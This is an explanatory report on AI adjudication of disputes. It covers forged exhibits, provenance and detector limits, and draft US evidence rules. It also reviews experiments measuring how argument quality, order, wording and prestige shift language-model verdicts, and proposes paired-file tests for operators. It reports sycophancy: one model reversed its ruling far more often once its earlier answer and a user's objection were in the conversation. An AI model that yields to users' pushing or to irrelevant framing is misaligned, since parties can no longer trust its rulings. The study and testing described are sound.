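A missing original is weak evidence of fabrication, since honest people replace their phones and delete old messages. It is stronger evidence when a party has given a false reason for its absence, or has produced originals for every exhibit except the one in dispute.

A provenance record is a signed history attached to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the main standard for such records, which are called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program that supports the standard computes a hash of the picture, adds statements such as the time and the edits made, and signs the hash and statements with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the picture without adding to the record, the hash no longer matches.

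A valid credential shows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It cannot show that the scene was real, because a person can point a certified camera at a screen that displays a fake. A missing credential is even less informative, because many devices never add one, and a screenshot or an upload to an ordinary website can remove it. An adjudicator that treated unsigned photographs as suspect would mostly penalise people with older phones.

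Some AI companies also add watermarks, patterns that software can find but people normally cannot notice, to what their models generate. Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI who works on provenance, told the rules committee that each company runs its own watermarking system, so no universal check exists. She expects these systems to improve but never to become completely reliable. A forger can also choose a model that adds no watermark.

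Watermarks in text need even more caution. *deepfakes*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick, Beadon and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and apparently Google slightly bias the words their models pick so that software can later recognise the output. A claimant who writes poorly, or in a second language, may have a chatbot tidy up a truthful statement. The watermark would show that a model chose the words, which has no bearing on whether the statement is true.

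Ordinary metadata has no digital signature, and free software can edit it. Metadata that contradicts a party's account is therefore informative, but metadata that matches the account is not. Kolakowski qualified the reasoning with the phrase "assuming the veracity of the metadata". A contradiction can also have an innocent explanation, such as a camera whose owner never set the clock.

### What a detector's alarm is worth

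A detector is a program that developers train on many genuine and synthetic files to score how closely a new file resembles the synthetic ones. The institution sets a threshold and flags any file that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. A score of "90% synthetic" does not mean that nine in ten files with that score are fake, although the score often looks like a probability.

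Detectors work best on material that resembles their training data. Exhibits in real disputes have usually been sent through a messaging app, reduced in resolution, and cropped or captioned, and the forger may have used a generator that the detector's developers never saw. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on videos, audio recordings and images that had circulated online during 2024. On the usual measure of performance, openly available detectors scored 50% lower on these videos than on older test sets, 48% lower on the audio and 45% lower on the images. Commercial detectors did better but were still worse than human forensic analysts.

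Those fakes are now two years old, and the generators have improved. Anderson told the committee in October 2026 that she does not believe any scientific method will exist to detect AI images in the future. This is a forecast, and her company works on provenance records, which become more important if detection fails. Still, she has access to the newest generators, and her view is a reason for institutions not to rely on a detector's advertised accuracy.

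Buyers often cannot check that accuracy. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) observes that many of the most capable tools are proprietary and that their makers are reluctant to disclose how they work. An institution can run its own test by collecting a few thousand photographs of known origin, such as ones its staff took with ordinary phones, sending them through the apps that claimants use, and counting how many the detector flags. Old photographs from an archive would be less suitable, because modern phones automatically sharpen and smooth pictures, and a detector may mistake this processing for AI generation.

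Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when few exhibits are fake. Suppose parties submit 10,000 photographs, of which 2% are fabricated, and a detector catches 90% of the fabricated ones and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It flags 180 of the 200 fabricated photographs and 490 of the 9,800 genuine ones, so about 27% of its 670 alarms are correct. If the institution adds a second check with the same error rates and independent errors, and acts only when both raise an alarm, about 87% of the photographs it acts on will be fabricated.

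However, two detectors are rarely independent. Their developers often train them on the same public collections, so they tend to miss fakes from the same new generators. Both may also react to heavy compression or a phone's smoothing. Suppose the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms and confirms 95% of its correct ones. Then only about 41% of the alarms that both raise are correct.

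| Checks on 10,000 photographs, 200 of them fabricated | Fakes flagged | Honest photographs flagged | Alarms that are right | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 180 | 490 | 27% | 20 |
| The detector and an independent check | 162 | about 25 | 87% | 38 |
| The detector and a similar detector | 171 | 245 | 41% | 29 |

The second check should therefore use a different kind of information. A courier's delivery log doesn't depend on image compression, so its errors are mostly unrelated to the detector's.

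### Corroboration, the other side and the human reviewer

Corroboration counts as independent only if the party who benefits could not have made it. A bank statement that the claimant uploads still needs checking itself, whereas a confirmation that the bank sends directly to the institution is much stronger. In the roofing dispute, the supplier's sales record could confirm that the contractor bought the materials it billed for, and an inspector's report could confirm that the photographs show the right roof. Marketplaces often hold useful records themselves, such as the pictures in the original listing.

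Daniel Capra, a law professor at Fordham who drafts for the rules committee, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge to an exhibit. The list includes odd or missing metadata, unexplained edits, a missing original, gaps in the record of who held the file, and outside evidence that contradicts the exhibit. Brinsa counts eight items, and at most two concern what a person could see or hear in the exhibit.

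The other party is often best able to spot a fake, because they know the object. The Airbnb guest had sat in the room with the table, but she could help only because she had seen the host's pictures. An institution should therefore send both sides the full-size files, since a thumbnail might hide the detail that exposes a forgery, and give them enough time to respond.

An opponent's specific objection also makes a detector more useful. Suppose 30% of the photographs that parties dispute with a stated reason are fabricated (another invented figure). Among 1,000 such photographs, the same detector would flag 270 fakes and 35 honest pictures, so about 89% of the flagged photographs would be fake. This advantage disappears when the respondent never answers. A claimant who expects no answer can submit poor forgeries with little risk, so some uncontested claims should be checked at random.

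The human reviewer comes last and should not be relied on to spot fakes by eye. If Norder is right about recent models, a person looking at a picture will do little better than guess. The reviewer needs the stored original, the result of every check (including the ones that found nothing) and the detector's measured false-alarm rate. They also need the power to do things the documents-only process cannot, such as calling the eyewitness or asking the host to walk through the apartment on a live video call, following directions he could not have prepared for.

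These checks cost money, and a $30 claim does not justify hiring a forensic examiner. For small sums, an institution can still ask for the original and let the other side see it. If it cannot resolve a serious doubt at a reasonable price, it should decide the claim on the remaining evidence and record why, because a later reader would otherwise take the outcome as a finding that the photograph was genuine or forged.

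### Federal Rules of Evidence 707 and 901(c)

US federal courts have two draft rules on AI evidence, neither in force as of late 2026. The rules would not bind arbitrators or marketplaces, but they set out carefully who should have to prove what.

Proposed Rule 707 concerns evidence that a party admits came from AI, such as a program's conclusion that two paintings are by the same artist. Rule 702 requires an expert who gives that opinion in court to show sufficient data and reliable methods. A party can currently avoid this test by submitting the program's output without an expert, and Rule 707 would apply the same test to that output. Commentators cited in National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* have pointed out that the rule does nothing about a forged video, because the person who submits one denies that AI made it.

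The rule could, however, apply to the detectors. A report that rates a video "94% synthetic" is itself the output of an AI system. If a party showed one to a jury without an expert, the draft would require proof that the detector was reliable. The committee's draft note suggests asking whether the developers validated the system in conditions similar to the case and whether anyone independent has evaluated it. A detector with good results only on laboratory images would do badly on both questions. The drafts may matter less when the detector's report goes only to the judge, because judges are mostly not bound by the evidence rules when deciding whether to admit an exhibit.

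The committee published a first version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* counts more than 70 written responses. Many commenters objected that "machine-generated" could cover almost any software, and the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, worried that ordinary surveillance footage would face stricter tests. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), by the committee's chair, Furman, explains that the committee narrowed the wording to artificial intelligence and added a notice requirement, but decided in May 2026 not to publish the new version yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

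Draft Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes. Under the present Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that an exhibit is genuine, and testimony from a witness who recognises it is usually enough. Under the draft, an opponent who alleges that generative AI fabricated an exhibit must first offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is fake. If the opponent does so, the party relying on the exhibit must persuade the judge that it is more likely genuine than not. A witness's recognition would ordinarily no longer be enough, since a good fake can also deceive an honest witness.

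The disagreement is mainly about whether the rule is needed yet. Of the 931 judges who replied to a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, only 15 reported that a litigant had challenged a photograph or recording as a deepfake. Furman cites the survey as a reason to wait. But the survey leaves out fakes that nobody challenged, and it covers only federal courts. Brinsa mentions a Virginia state judge who described family cases as a hotbed for fabricated images. Waiting also has a drawback, because a rule takes years to adopt. The committee has responded by keeping a finished draft in reserve.

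On 15 October 2026 the committee heard expert panels on both drafts. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panelists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and that the committee appeared split over the deepfake rule. The rule's latest text, which Capra circulated in September, was still a working draft that the committee had not approved.

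Canada is taking a somewhat different approach. The Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that an Ontario committee has sent proposed rules on AI evidence to the province's attorney general. The consultation draft would exclude successfully challenged material unless the party relying on it shows that its value as proof exceeds the prejudice it could cause.

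The two steps in the US draft suit an automated adjudicator reasonably well, but they should be changed so that the institution requires the original as soon as someone gives a specific reason for doubt, and only then decides whether that person has shown enough. An opponent who has seen only a compressed copy may be unable to show that it is fake, because the best evidence of fabrication is in the original, which the other party holds. A company that can pay for forensic analysis might manage, but a guest on a rental platform probably would not.

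### When a party calls genuine evidence fake

Warnings about deepfakes also help people who want to discredit real evidence. Lawyers call this the "liar's dividend", and it has already appeared in criminal courts. Blakes reports that in the Canadian case *R. v. Flett*, the accused claimed that Snapchat videos of them brandishing a handgun were deepfakes and asked the court to exclude the videos unless someone proved them real. The court held that they were merely raising the "spectre of AI". It also relied on testimony that the people in the videos looked as the accused had when police arrested them. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that in *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

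Guidance published in 2026 by the Canadian Judicial Council, a national body of senior judges, advises judges to decide a claim that evidence is fabricated by looking at the rest of the evidence. It advises them not to accept the claim merely because the technology exists, and not to dismiss it out of hand. US federal judges seem to take a similar approach. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the survey that an objection that calls evidence a "deepfake" without any support fails in most federal courtrooms.

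An automated adjudicator may be easier to sway than these judges were. If it gives less weight to any disputed exhibit, a party can weaken the best photograph against them by writing one sentence. Making the accusation takes little effort, whereas the honest party might spend days looking for an old phone. An accusation should therefore start the checks, and only their findings should change the exhibit's weight. The institution can test the adjudicator by adding an unsupported claim of fakery to old cases and seeing whether the draft decisions change.

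A party who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can run it through several detectors and submit only the result that most suggests fabrication. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine pictures, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is lower if the detectors tend to make the same errors, but it would still be well above 5%. A party who relies on a detector's report should have to list every detector they tried and the result from each.

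Demanding better records to stop forgers also disadvantages honest people who don't have them. A large landlord may have timestamped inspection photographs on a system that logs every change, while the tenant has only a screenshot from a lost phone. If the adjudicator rewards documentation, the landlord will look more credible even when the tenant is right. Brinsa makes the same complaint about courts, where he expects whoever owns the record of a file's history to have the advantage.

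### Real photographs with false captions, and lies in plain text

The checks above look for files that someone made or altered, so they offer little protection against a genuine photograph with a false description. A seller can photograph a parcel on the wrong doorstep, and a contractor can submit a picture of a sound roof on another building. The pixels, the metadata and even the signature may all be genuine. A recorded time and location would help, if the device stored them and the party left them in the file. Comparing cases can reveal a picture used in several claims, but it can't catch one used only once.

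Authentic documents can also record false events. A friendly supplier may issue a real invoice for work that nobody did. Two people planning a fraud can stage a conversation on their own phones, and the exported messages will be genuine. Both would pass a detector and might have a sound record of where they came from. Investigators therefore have to check the event itself, for example whether a payment left the bank or whether the materials reached the site.

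Plain text is even harder to check, because a typed statement has no pixels to examine and proof that a chatbot wrote it would not make it untrue. In the past, contradictions often exposed forgers, because it takes effort to keep a long false story consistent across a statement, a timeline and thirty emails. A language model can do much of that work. An automated adjudicator that scores accounts by their consistency may then score the invented one higher, because honest witnesses misremember dates and correct themselves. An invented case citation is easier to expose, because anyone can look up the case. If only two people were present at a conversation and one of them lies about it consistently, a documents-only process can only compare their two accounts, and a human reviewer who suspects a lie will usually have to question them both.

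## Measuring how far framing and advocacy change the decision

A party can also influence an automated adjudicator with a filing that contains only true facts and no hidden text. The roofing contractor might open with the unpaid invoices or with the quality of the work, sound calm or wounded, and mention that a well-known engineer admires the firm. If these choices change the verdict, that is a framing effect, because they don't change the facts of the dispute or the law. To detect one, an institution has to give its system different versions of the same case and compare the results, since the file itself contains no error that an inspection could find.

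### How Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability

Advocacy is the broadest kind of framing, since a skilled advocate chooses the points as well as the words. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how far a model's decision depends on who argues the case. To avoid easy cases, which a competent judge should get right whatever the lawyers write, Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. An AI model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and a statement of the legal question.

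GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, with instructions to be honest and faithful to the facts, for a total of 1,200 arguments. For each trial, software picked a case at random, drew one argument per side from two different advocates, and shuffled their order. Twenty judge configurations, mostly pairs of the same model with more and less reasoning, then decided the same trials, making about 24,000 decisions in total.

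Chance assigned the advocates to the sides, so a judge that ignored the advocacy would let each of them win about half the time. Persuadability is the departure from that half. If two advocates meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, then

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The score is 0 when the wins are equal and 0.5 when one advocate wins every trial. For a group of advocates, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences in wins for all pairs and divide by twice the total number of trials.

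The score can't be negative, so random variation raises it slightly. With 100 trials per pair, a judge unaffected by the advocates would still score about 0.04 on average.

Across all pairs, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20. Suttle and Lillis say this means the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, although their highest score corresponds to 70%. In the most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% of trials before the least persuadable judge and over 90% before the most persuadable one, a DeepSeek model. Every judge's results differed from an even split by more than chance would explain.

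The large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored about 0.10 to 0.13, and the DeepSeek models scored 0.16 to 0.20. More reasoning lowered the score in five of six comparisons among the commercial models but raised it for several smaller models. Only one of these differences was statistically significant.

### Why a low score can come from guessing

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, between 0.08 and 0.09. This may mean that the model forms a view and keeps to it, but the formula would also give a low score to a judge that decided at random, because advocates can't influence a random choice.

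To separate them, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. This changed the outcome in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, and between 14% and 38% for the other judges. Going by the figures in the results table, seven judges consistently favoured one position, five of them leaning towards the second party, although the number given in the text is eight.

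Some of these changes may be random variation between runs. A model that gives one answer with probability q, and otherwise gives the other, will disagree with itself across two identical runs with probability 2q(1 − q). Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its more common answer 89% of the time when it decided without any arguments and with little reasoning. Two identical runs would then disagree in between 11% and 20% of trials, depending on how much the uncertainty was concentrated in a few cases. Reversing the order changed 11% of decisions, so the order may have had no effect on this model. For GPT-5-nano, the same calculation gives at most 40%, well below the 58% of decisions that changed when the order was reversed. The comparison is rough because a model may be more or less consistent once it has arguments to read. Running the unchanged file twice would have measured the random variation directly.

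The researchers also ran a one-sided test. The judge first decided the case from the facts alone. It then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had rejected, with no argument for the other side. In one version, the judge decided again without seeing its earlier answer. In another, it saw that answer, followed by the argument as the user's reply.

| Judge configuration | Persuadability, all pairs | Outcome changed when the order was reversed | Outcome changed after a one-sided argument | The same, with the first answer included |
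|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the later tests), more reasoning | 0.11 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.20 | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano changed its answer after 82% of the one-sided arguments, so its low score did not come from resistance to persuasion. When it received two opposing arguments, the wins were roughly even, apparently because it could not distinguish the stronger argument from the weaker one. Gemini's low score fits a model that reaches its own decision, since a good argument for the other side seldom changed the result.

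An adjudicator also reads only the claimant's case when the respondent misses the deadline. On hard questions like these, the claimant's argument could work almost always or seldom, depending on the model chosen.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of fresh trials but in 55% when its earlier answer was part of the conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models acquire from being trained to be helpful. An institution would recreate the second condition if it showed one party a provisional ruling and fed that party's objection back into the same conversation.

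### What made some arguments more persuasive

A judge should respond to a better legal argument, so the judges were doing their job if GPT-5.1 won by raising a point that GPT-4o had missed, but not if it won on fluency. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to separate content from style and found some evidence that content matters, but they could not determine how much.

The clearest comparison set two copies of the same advocate against each other, one that had read a summary of the real lawyers' arguments and one that had seen only the facts. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups (two advocates before four judges), with win rates from 51% to 68%, though only one result was statistically significant by itself. Chance alone would produce eight wins out of eight about once in 256 attempts if the match-ups were independent, but they shared the same cases and arguments.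 The weaker advocate, GPT-4o, gained more from the summary, as one would expect if it had been missing legal points.

They also compared countries. Models probably know US law better than Irish law, so they should be better at recognising a strong legal argument in a US case. Persuadability was indeed lower for the Irish cases than for the US ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, although the differences between countries were significant in only 13. With five cases per country, differences between the individual cases could account for much of this.

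Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, and guessing would give about 90. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. The judge models also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The models may have been reacting to something that lawyers do not value, but it is hard to be sure with only two readers who disagreed this often.

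Among judges with a significant preference about the number of arguments, all four Qwen configurations and one GPT-5-nano configuration favoured the advocate who made more, with win rates of up to 59%. Gemini 3 Pro and one GPT-5.1 configuration favoured the advocate who made fewer. Submissions that opened with a precedent did worse than others before Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 but better before most other judges. These are correlations, and a party with a strong precedent will naturally put it first. Still, they suggest that padding a submission would help before some models and hurt before others, so a party gains from knowing which model the institution uses.

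### Authority, sympathy and the wording of the question

*AFL-Law*, a set of tests that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps the legal arguments in 100 Indian Supreme Court cases the same and changes only details that should not matter. A model first decides a neutral version of each case, then versions with an irrelevant expert endorsement for one side, with wording that favours one side, or in another language. The models tested were GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning, Llama 4 and two versions of Grok 4.

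The irrelevant endorsement changed 37% of verdicts for one Grok version and 33% for Llama 4. Favourable wording had a much larger effect, changing every verdict for the other Grok version and 71% for GPT-5.4. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's figure to 76%. Translation into Hindi, Chinese or Spanish changed fewer verdicts. More reasoning made the results more stable in Chinese and Spanish but not in Hindi.

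A rate of 100% does not mean that every reworded filing wins. If a test frames each case once for each side, a model that always follows the framing will score 100%, because one of the two framings must oppose its neutral verdict. The headline figures also don't show how often the verdict changes when the same case is rerun unchanged, so some of the changes may be random. If the rise from 71% to 76% rests on 100 cases, it amounts to five verdicts, which is weak evidence that reasoning makes the problem worse, though it does count against the idea that reasoning removes it.

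*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested how sympathy and prestige affect five models, with ten runs per prompt. In the sympathy test, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who breaks it in one version. The models rated the student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale in that version, although being a victim should not make her a better person. The increase was 0.5 in the earlier human study that Liu used for comparison.

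To test the effect of prestige, Liu described the same employment discrimination by an ordinary company and by a famous one. The famous company had to pay about 1.6 to 3 times as much, depending on the model, while the ratio based on human decisions was 3. This test does not entirely isolate prestige, because punitive damages can lawfully depend on a defendant's wealth. In an embezzlement case, DeepSeek sentenced a doctor to about a year more than a receptionist, while the sentences from three other models differed by less than four months in either direction. Changing an expert witness's affiliation from Ohio State to Yale shifted the models' ratings of how likely a death sentence was by at most 0.6 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 for human jurors.

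The study is small, and its results varied widely between identical runs. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded anywhere from $20 million to $325 million in the company case. An average of ten such answers is weak evidence for or against a modest effect.

The institution's own wording can also change the decision. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models each question in a positive and a negative form, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A consistent model would answer yes to one and no to the other. GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers on 5.7% of items on average and GPT-5 on 5.8%, while the smallest Llama model did so on 66%. Llama models tended to answer yes to either form, and OpenAI's models tended to answer no.

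The 3,300 items concerned truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and attempts to bypass safety rules, so the rates may differ for legal questions. The mechanism would still matter in arbitration, because the AAA's rules let the parties comment on the list of key issues. A party could try to have "Was the notice valid?" rewritten as "Was the notice defective?" The two questions are logically equivalent, so a human arbitrator would have little reason to object.

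### Summaries written for one side

An adjudicator that works from slanted summaries can be biased before it considers the verdict. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models, o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Each model wrote as a judge, as a lawyer for each side (with a prosecutor on one side in criminal cases), and with no assigned role.

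Another model compared o1's summaries with those on a Swiss law blog and scored the omissions for bias from 0 (none) to 10. The summaries o1 wrote in the role of a judge scored 6.5, and those it wrote as a defence, plaintiff's or respondent's lawyer scored about half a point higher. The high score for the judge's role suggests that the scores reflect ordinary differences in length and selection as well as bias, so the gap between roles is more informative than the scores themselves.

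A finer measure compared how often a summary included facts that helped a side with how often it included facts that hurt it. The defence summaries favoured the defence by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and summaries written with no assigned role favoured it by nearly 5. Yet three people with Swiss legal training, who read the summaries of ten cases, rated all of o1's defence summaries and fewer than one in five of its prosecution summaries as favourable to the defence. Counting facts missed most of what these readers noticed, partly because the model was instructed to lead with the client's arguments and rebut the other side's. A summary could therefore include unfavourable facts and still argue against them.

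Cho and colleagues did not test whether a slanted summary changes a verdict, but they warn that a model could infer a user's role from context without any instruction. An institution that relies on AI summaries should therefore check that its system produces the same summary whichever party uploaded the document.

### Human judges and openness to persuasion

One reply is that judges are supposed to be persuadable, because the right to be heard would be worthless if no argument could change a judge's mind. Suttle and Lillis accept this and do not propose a correct score. They regard how much persuadability is acceptable as a political question that depends partly on how a justice system treats people who argue badly.

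The reply works for legal arguments but not for tone, the order of statements, or praise from an irrelevant expert, because none of these entitles a party to win. An institution can therefore require that changing them has no effect on the decision beyond ordinary variation, even if it cannot say how persuadable its system should be.

Human judges also fall short of that standard. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with earlier results from Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople. The people and models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in simplified versions of six real criminal cases. Some received the incriminating evidence first and others last, and some also had to give a provisional rating halfway through. The human participants gave 715 final ratings, and each model gave 720 under matching instructions.

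| | Rise in guilt rating when incriminating evidence came last | The same, with a provisional rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The human figures combine professionals and laypeople, so they do not show how large the effect is for judges alone. On this measure, GPT-5.2 was steadier than the human participants. Asking for a provisional view widened the gap for all three, which is a reason to be cautious about procedures that reach a decision in stages.

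Other evidence also suggests that people are not immune. Liu cites an experiment in which the number on rigged dice influenced sentencing decisions, and prestige had a larger effect on people than on models in most of Liu's comparisons. In Posner and Saran's experiment, sympathy for a party influenced human judges but not GPT-4o. None of this work tests how advocacy by stronger and weaker lawyers affects human judges, as Suttle and Lillis did for models. Suttle and Lillis list that comparison as future work, so their results cannot show that a model is easier to persuade than the judge it might replace.

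Even if framing and advocacy swayed AI and human judges equally on average, parties could exploit the effect more easily with an AI. A party could test fifty drafts on a simulator like the AAA's, whereas human judges differ and a lawyer cannot test drafts on the one who will hear the case. But AI could also narrow the gap between advocates. Claude and Gemini were about equally persuasive in most of the trials between them, so two parties who both use good drafting tools might cancel out each other's advantage, though a tenant who writes her own statement without such tools would still be at a disadvantage.

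### A paired-file test before launch

An operator can measure framing effects before using the system to decide real cases. This works like the paired test for hidden instructions, except that the second version of each old case changes only the presentation.

| What changes | Example in the roofing dispute | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | The contractor complains bitterly about the unpaid invoices instead of listing them | Every fact and legal argument |
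| Order | The owner's statement comes before the contractor's | Every sentence |
| Emphasis | The leak appears on the first page instead of the fourth | Every fact and its wording |
| Named authority | A sentence mentions that a famous engineer admires the firm | All evidence about this roof |

Each pair should differ in only one respect. The prompts in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, by Xie, He and colleagues, differed in more than one. Five models set compensation in 10,000 Chinese labour cases, then did so again with some of the material in the prompt replaced by social-media figures on public anger. On average, one legal model went from awarding 85% more than the real courts to 287% more, while DeepSeek V2.5 went only from 40% to 48% more. Because other material was removed when the figures were added, the change cannot be attributed to public opinion alone.

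A language model can write the reworded versions, but it may drop a date or strengthen a claim. A lawyer who does not know which side the new version favours should confirm that the original and reworded files contain the same facts and arguments. For tone, emphasis and authority, half of the versions should favour the claimant and half the respondent, or a general bias towards one side could be mistaken for a framing effect.

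The system then decides each case three times, twice from the original file and once from the reworded one. The two runs of the original show how often the verdict changes without any change to the file. Suppose the operator tests 700 cases. If the two original runs disagree in 70 of them (10%) and the reworded file disagrees with the first original run in 105 (15%), rewording accounts for about 5 percentage points. Without the repeat run, the operator would attribute the full 15% to rewording, which is about three times its effect.

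The direction of the changes also matters, because random changes should favour each side about equally often. If 75 of the 105 changes favoured the side that the rewording was meant to help and 30 went against it, the net shift is 45 cases out of 700, or 6.4 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points either way. The operator needs both the net shift and the total number of changes, because opposite effects can cancel out. Reversing the order changed 58% of GPT-5-nano's outcomes, yet the party listed first won 51% of the time, which would look almost perfectly fair on its own.

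The number of cases needed depends on how small an effect the operator wants to detect. The figures below give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. They assume that the repeat runs and the reworded runs use separate sets of cases. An operator who uses the same cases for both usually needs somewhat fewer.

| Verdicts that change between identical runs | Verdicts that change after rewording | Cases needed in each set |
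|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 2% | 5% | about 585 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |

These have to be different cases, because fifty rewordings of each of ten files produce 500 pairs but are weak evidence about an eleventh dispute. The existing experiments are small by this standard. Suttle and Lillis used 15 cases, and Bessis and colleagues used six.

The measured rate also depends on the mix of cases. Framing will mostly change the result where the merits are close, so any system will look steady on an archive full of easy claims. If rewording changes 20% of verdicts in close cases and 1% in the rest, and one case in ten is close, the overall rate is only 2.9%. The operator should therefore report close cases separately. A case is probably close if the original runs disagree on it or if it divided a panel of arbitrators. For the same reason, the rates that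 Suttle and Lillis found on split appeals are probably higher than an ordinary caseload would produce.

Counting winners can also miss the effect. A contractor who claims $60,000 may win under both versions but receive $45,000 under one and $55,000 under the other. For money claims, the operator should compare the amounts awarded, again judging any difference against the variation between identical runs. The operator should also look at the summaries and lists of issues that led to those amounts.

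The operator can use the same archive to measure persuadability. Two drafting tools of clearly different quality argue each case and then swap sides, and the operator applies Suttle and Lillis's formula to the wins. Distinguishing a true win rate of 60% from an even split takes about 200 trials. The one-sided test is worth adding because, without it, a low score could come from guessing.

These tests should run on the complete system, with the same instructions, text extraction and search tools as real cases. The operator should set the acceptable limits before seeing the results, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. This can happen at short notice; Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro by the time Suttle and Lillis ran their follow-up tests, so they had to use its successor. Publishing the overall rates would let parties judge the system, but publishing the wordings that worked best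 would help anyone who wanted to exploit them.

### What the experiments leave untested on newer models

Most of the published figures are for models that their makers have since replaced. The main persuadability experiment used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its strongest judges. Hwang and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5, and the study of partisan summaries used o1 and Llama 3.3. The most recent OpenAI model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.4, in *AFL-Law*.

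Nobody can safely extrapolate from these results to a newer model. The effect of evidence order fell by roughly two thirds or more between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which suggests newer models may be less easily swayed. But one-sided wording changed the verdict of the even newer GPT-5.4 in most of the Indian cases. The two experiments used different cases and different kinds of framing, so progress on one may not carry over to the other.

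The experiments also differ from real arbitration in ways that a better model would not fix. Suttle and Lillis used condensed facts and 300-word arguments by AI advocates, whereas a construction file may contain hundreds of pages by lawyers, engineers and the parties. Their cases depended on legal questions, while many small disputes depend on whom to believe. The judge models decided alone, so the experiments did not test whether a human arbitrator reviewing a draft decision would notice that the wording had changed the result.

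## Reducing the effect of framing

If a paired-file test shows a framing effect, the operator can switch to a model that is less sensitive to framing, but every judge configuration that Suttle and Lillis tested favoured the stronger advocate to some degree. The other remedies change the procedure around the model. Each addresses only some kinds of framing, and researchers have tested few of them on legal cases.

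### Deciding each case in both orders

The system decides the case in two separate runs, one with the claimant's submission first and one with the respondent's first. If both runs favour the same party, that result becomes the draft. If they differ, either the order or chance settled the outcome, and a person decides the case.

The amount of human review depends heavily on the model. At the reversal rates that Suttle and Lillis measured, reviewers would receive about 110 of 1,000 hard cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro (11%) and about 580 with GPT-5-nano at minimal reasoning (58%). If each review takes two hours (a figure assumed for illustration), reviewers would spend 220 hours with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1,160 with GPT-5-nano, so a model that is cheaper to run can cost more overall. GPT-5-nano's other 420 verdicts also deserve little trust, because a judge that decided by coin toss would reach the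 same verdict twice in half of all cases.

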